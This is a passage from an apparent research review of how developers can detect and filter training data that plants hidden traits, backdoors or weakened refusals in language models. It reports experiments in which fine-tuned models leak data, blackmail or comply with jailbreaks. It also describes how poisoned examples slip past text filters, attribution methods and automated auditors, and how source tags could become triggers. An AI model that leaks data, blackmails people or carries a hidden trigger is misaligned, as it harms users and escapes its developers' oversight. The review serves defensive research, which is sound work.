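| No fine-tuning | 4.6% |
| Public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| Benign from the start, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Benign from the start, written by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Harmful actions included | 24.9% |
| Harmful actions removed | 24.6% |

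Removing the harmful actions made almost no difference, although the remaining steps looked routine. Dixit sees this as a form of phantom transfer, in which the instruction to write harmful records leaves a tendency throughout each record, not only in its harmful steps. The experiment doesn't show whether that tendency comes from the wording of the tool calls or from their choice and order. Deleting steps left gaps in the records, and Dixit did not test whether gaps alone would affect the model.

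The harm was also narrow. None of the models schemed against its developers in a separate set of tests, and the blackmail rate stayed below 3%. The leaking rates come from 1,000 samples of a single scenario, so they are precise for that scenario but may not apply to others.

### When reading the text is enough

Text filters did very badly against phantom transfer. Draganov and colleagues told a judge model exactly how the attack worked and which subject it promoted, but it flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. The best filter based on word frequencies flagged 5.4%. The filters flagged clean data at comparable rates, so a flag was little evidence of poisoning. Having another model rewrite every answer worked better in some cases. With GPT-4.1 mini as the student, rewriting reduced the preference for Reagan from 78% to 24%, but the preference for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to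 52%.

The same kinds of filter easily detected some more conventional attacks. Paulo and colleagues show that text filters can work very well when the examples are overtly bad. They used a content classifier called WildGuard on a dataset of half good and half bad advice. It separated the halves with an AUC of 0.9998, and removing examples by its score changed the trained model's misalignment about as much as removing them by estimated influence.

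WildGuard was less useful when all the advice was bad. Training on groups of examples that it rated more harmful tended to produce more misaligned models. But removing the 20% that it rated most harmful had no significant effect on the misalignment rate, while removing the 20% with the most estimated influence lowered it only slightly, from 45% to about 40%. Training on a random 5% of the bad advice, about 300 examples, produced roughly the full misalignment rate, so a developer with data like this should remove all of it instead of looking for the worst part.

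### Scoring an example's effect on the model

For benign data that weakens refusals, Zhang and colleagues propose scoring each example by how far it would push a model towards compliance. Their method, DataShield, first compares the model's internal activity during harmful answers with its activity during refusals of the same requests. The difference gives a direction v. If h(y) is the activity for the model's own answer and h(y′) the activity for the answer in the training data, the score is

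(h(y′) − h(y)) · v.

A harmless answer can get a high score if the model's representation of it resembles that of compliance. To save computing time, DataShield estimates h(y) from the prompt instead of generating the model's own answer.

The researchers took 10,000 examples from each dataset and removed the highest-scoring 20%. The table shows attack success rates on one of their three safety tests.

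| Model and dataset | Original model | All examples | After filtering |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 14.25% |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 12.75% | 79.00% | 60.00% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.00% | 61.75% | 32.50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.00% | 80.50% | 47.00% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 9.50% | 61.75% | 26.75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Dolly | 9.50% | 78.50% | 51.25% |

Filtering helped in every case, but only Llama 3 with Alpaca came close to its original safety. A competing method that removed the same number of examples often achieved little, so the smaller size of the filtered datasets doesn't explain the improvement.

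Reddy and colleagues compare the gradient of each training example with the gradients of harmful answers, reasoning that examples with similar gradients push the model the same way. They first tested this on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad data misbehaves much more broadly. The data were 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 matching examples of secure code. In a Mistral model that had become misaligned, the gradients separated the two sets with an AUC of 0.865, but in a Qwen model the AUC was only 0.604.

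The researchers then applied the method to Tulu 3, a dataset of 939,343 examples used to fine-tune general assistants. Computing the gradients took about an hour on eight graphics processors. Removing the 20% of examples closest to unsafe answers reduced the success rate of an automated jailbreak from 47.7% to 37% for a Qwen model, from 38% to 30% for Llama and from 48% to 41% for Olmo. Removing the same number based on a language model's judgment of each example's text left the rates at 47.3%, 39% and 46%. The gradient filter's advantage was modest and required removing nearly 188,000 examples, though the models mostly kept their other abilities.

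Studies disagree on whether any selection of ordinary data is safe to train on. In the DataShield tests, Zhang and colleagues trained only on the 1,000 examples with the lowest scores, and most models became safer than before. But *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports attack success rates above 52% even after training on the 100 benign examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. The two studies scored examples differently. They also trained differently, since the DataShield tests trained a small set of added parameters and the other study changed all of the model's parameters, so a filter that works with one training method may fail with another.

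### Tracing a trait back to its examples

Attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour. They could in principle find subliminal examples that no reader would suspect. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested three such methods on number sequences, with three models and three animal preferences for each model.

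The best method, EK-FAC, adjusts for how sensitive the model is to changes in different directions. It ranked individual tokens fairly well, but its ranking of whole examples had no detectable effect in three of the nine combinations of model and animal. The other two methods did worse. The researchers suggest that the trait depends on a few tokens scattered over many sequences, so averaging the scores within a sequence hides them.

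A stronger approach is to look for divergence tokens, the points where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. Finding them requires comparison teachers with other preferences, which a developer who received the dataset from outside would rarely have. Even the attribution methods needed examples of the unwanted behaviour to search for, so they can help only when a developer already knows which problem to investigate.

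### Keeping records of how data was made

Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where training data comes from and testing the teacher model that generated it. An undesirable trait in the teacher may be much easier to find by questioning the teacher than by reading its paraphrases.

Documentation of the data's origin would have to include more than the teacher model's name. In Dixit's experiment, Gemini wrote both the filtered records and the ones that were benign from the start, yet leaking differed by nine percentage points between the two sets. A developer would also need to know what instructions Gemini had followed and that someone had removed steps afterwards. An outside supplier could leave this out or lie about it.

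If developers record each example's source in a tag within the training data, the tag could become a trigger. Clarke and colleagues describe a mechanism in which any feature that appears only in the poisoned examples can become one, and the tag for the poisoned source would appear only there. They suggest removing or standardising source-specific tags and templates before mixing data, though they have not tested this. Developers could still keep a record of sources alongside the dataset, where the model would not see it during training.

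### Examining the trained model

Testing the finished model avoids having to predict what the data will do, but it can miss behaviours that appear only in certain settings. Draganov and colleagues asked trained models direct questions, such as what their favourite thing was, and had a judge look for anything odd. The judge flagged every model with the ordinary Reagan preference, but it also flagged a clean model 30% of the time. It did substantially worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger. An automated auditor called Petri could hardly distinguish the poisoned models from the clean one in either case.

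Testers can use the training data to decide where to look for context confusion. For example, a company that trains an assistant on advice about research data can test how it handles customers' data. Backdoors are harder to find this way because any name or phrase in the dataset could be the trigger.

Egan and colleagues propose a way to find a subliminal trait without knowing what it is. Their method, STIFLE, takes several datasets that the same teacher wrote for different tasks and fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each. The skills that each copy learns vary with the task, but the teacher's trait should push every copy in about the same direction. If Δ̄ is the average change in the parameters and S measures how the changes vary between copies, the estimated direction of the trait is proportional to

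S⁻¹Δ̄.

Multiplying by S⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions in which the copies disagree. In tests with animal preferences, the researchers recovered the trait and removed it with almost no effect on the models' performance. The method assumes that all the datasets transmit the trait equally and that the tasks don't require it. The developer also has to know which datasets came from the same teacher. The method returns a direction even when there is no trait, so someone has to amplify that direction in the model and judge whether the resulting behaviour is a problem.
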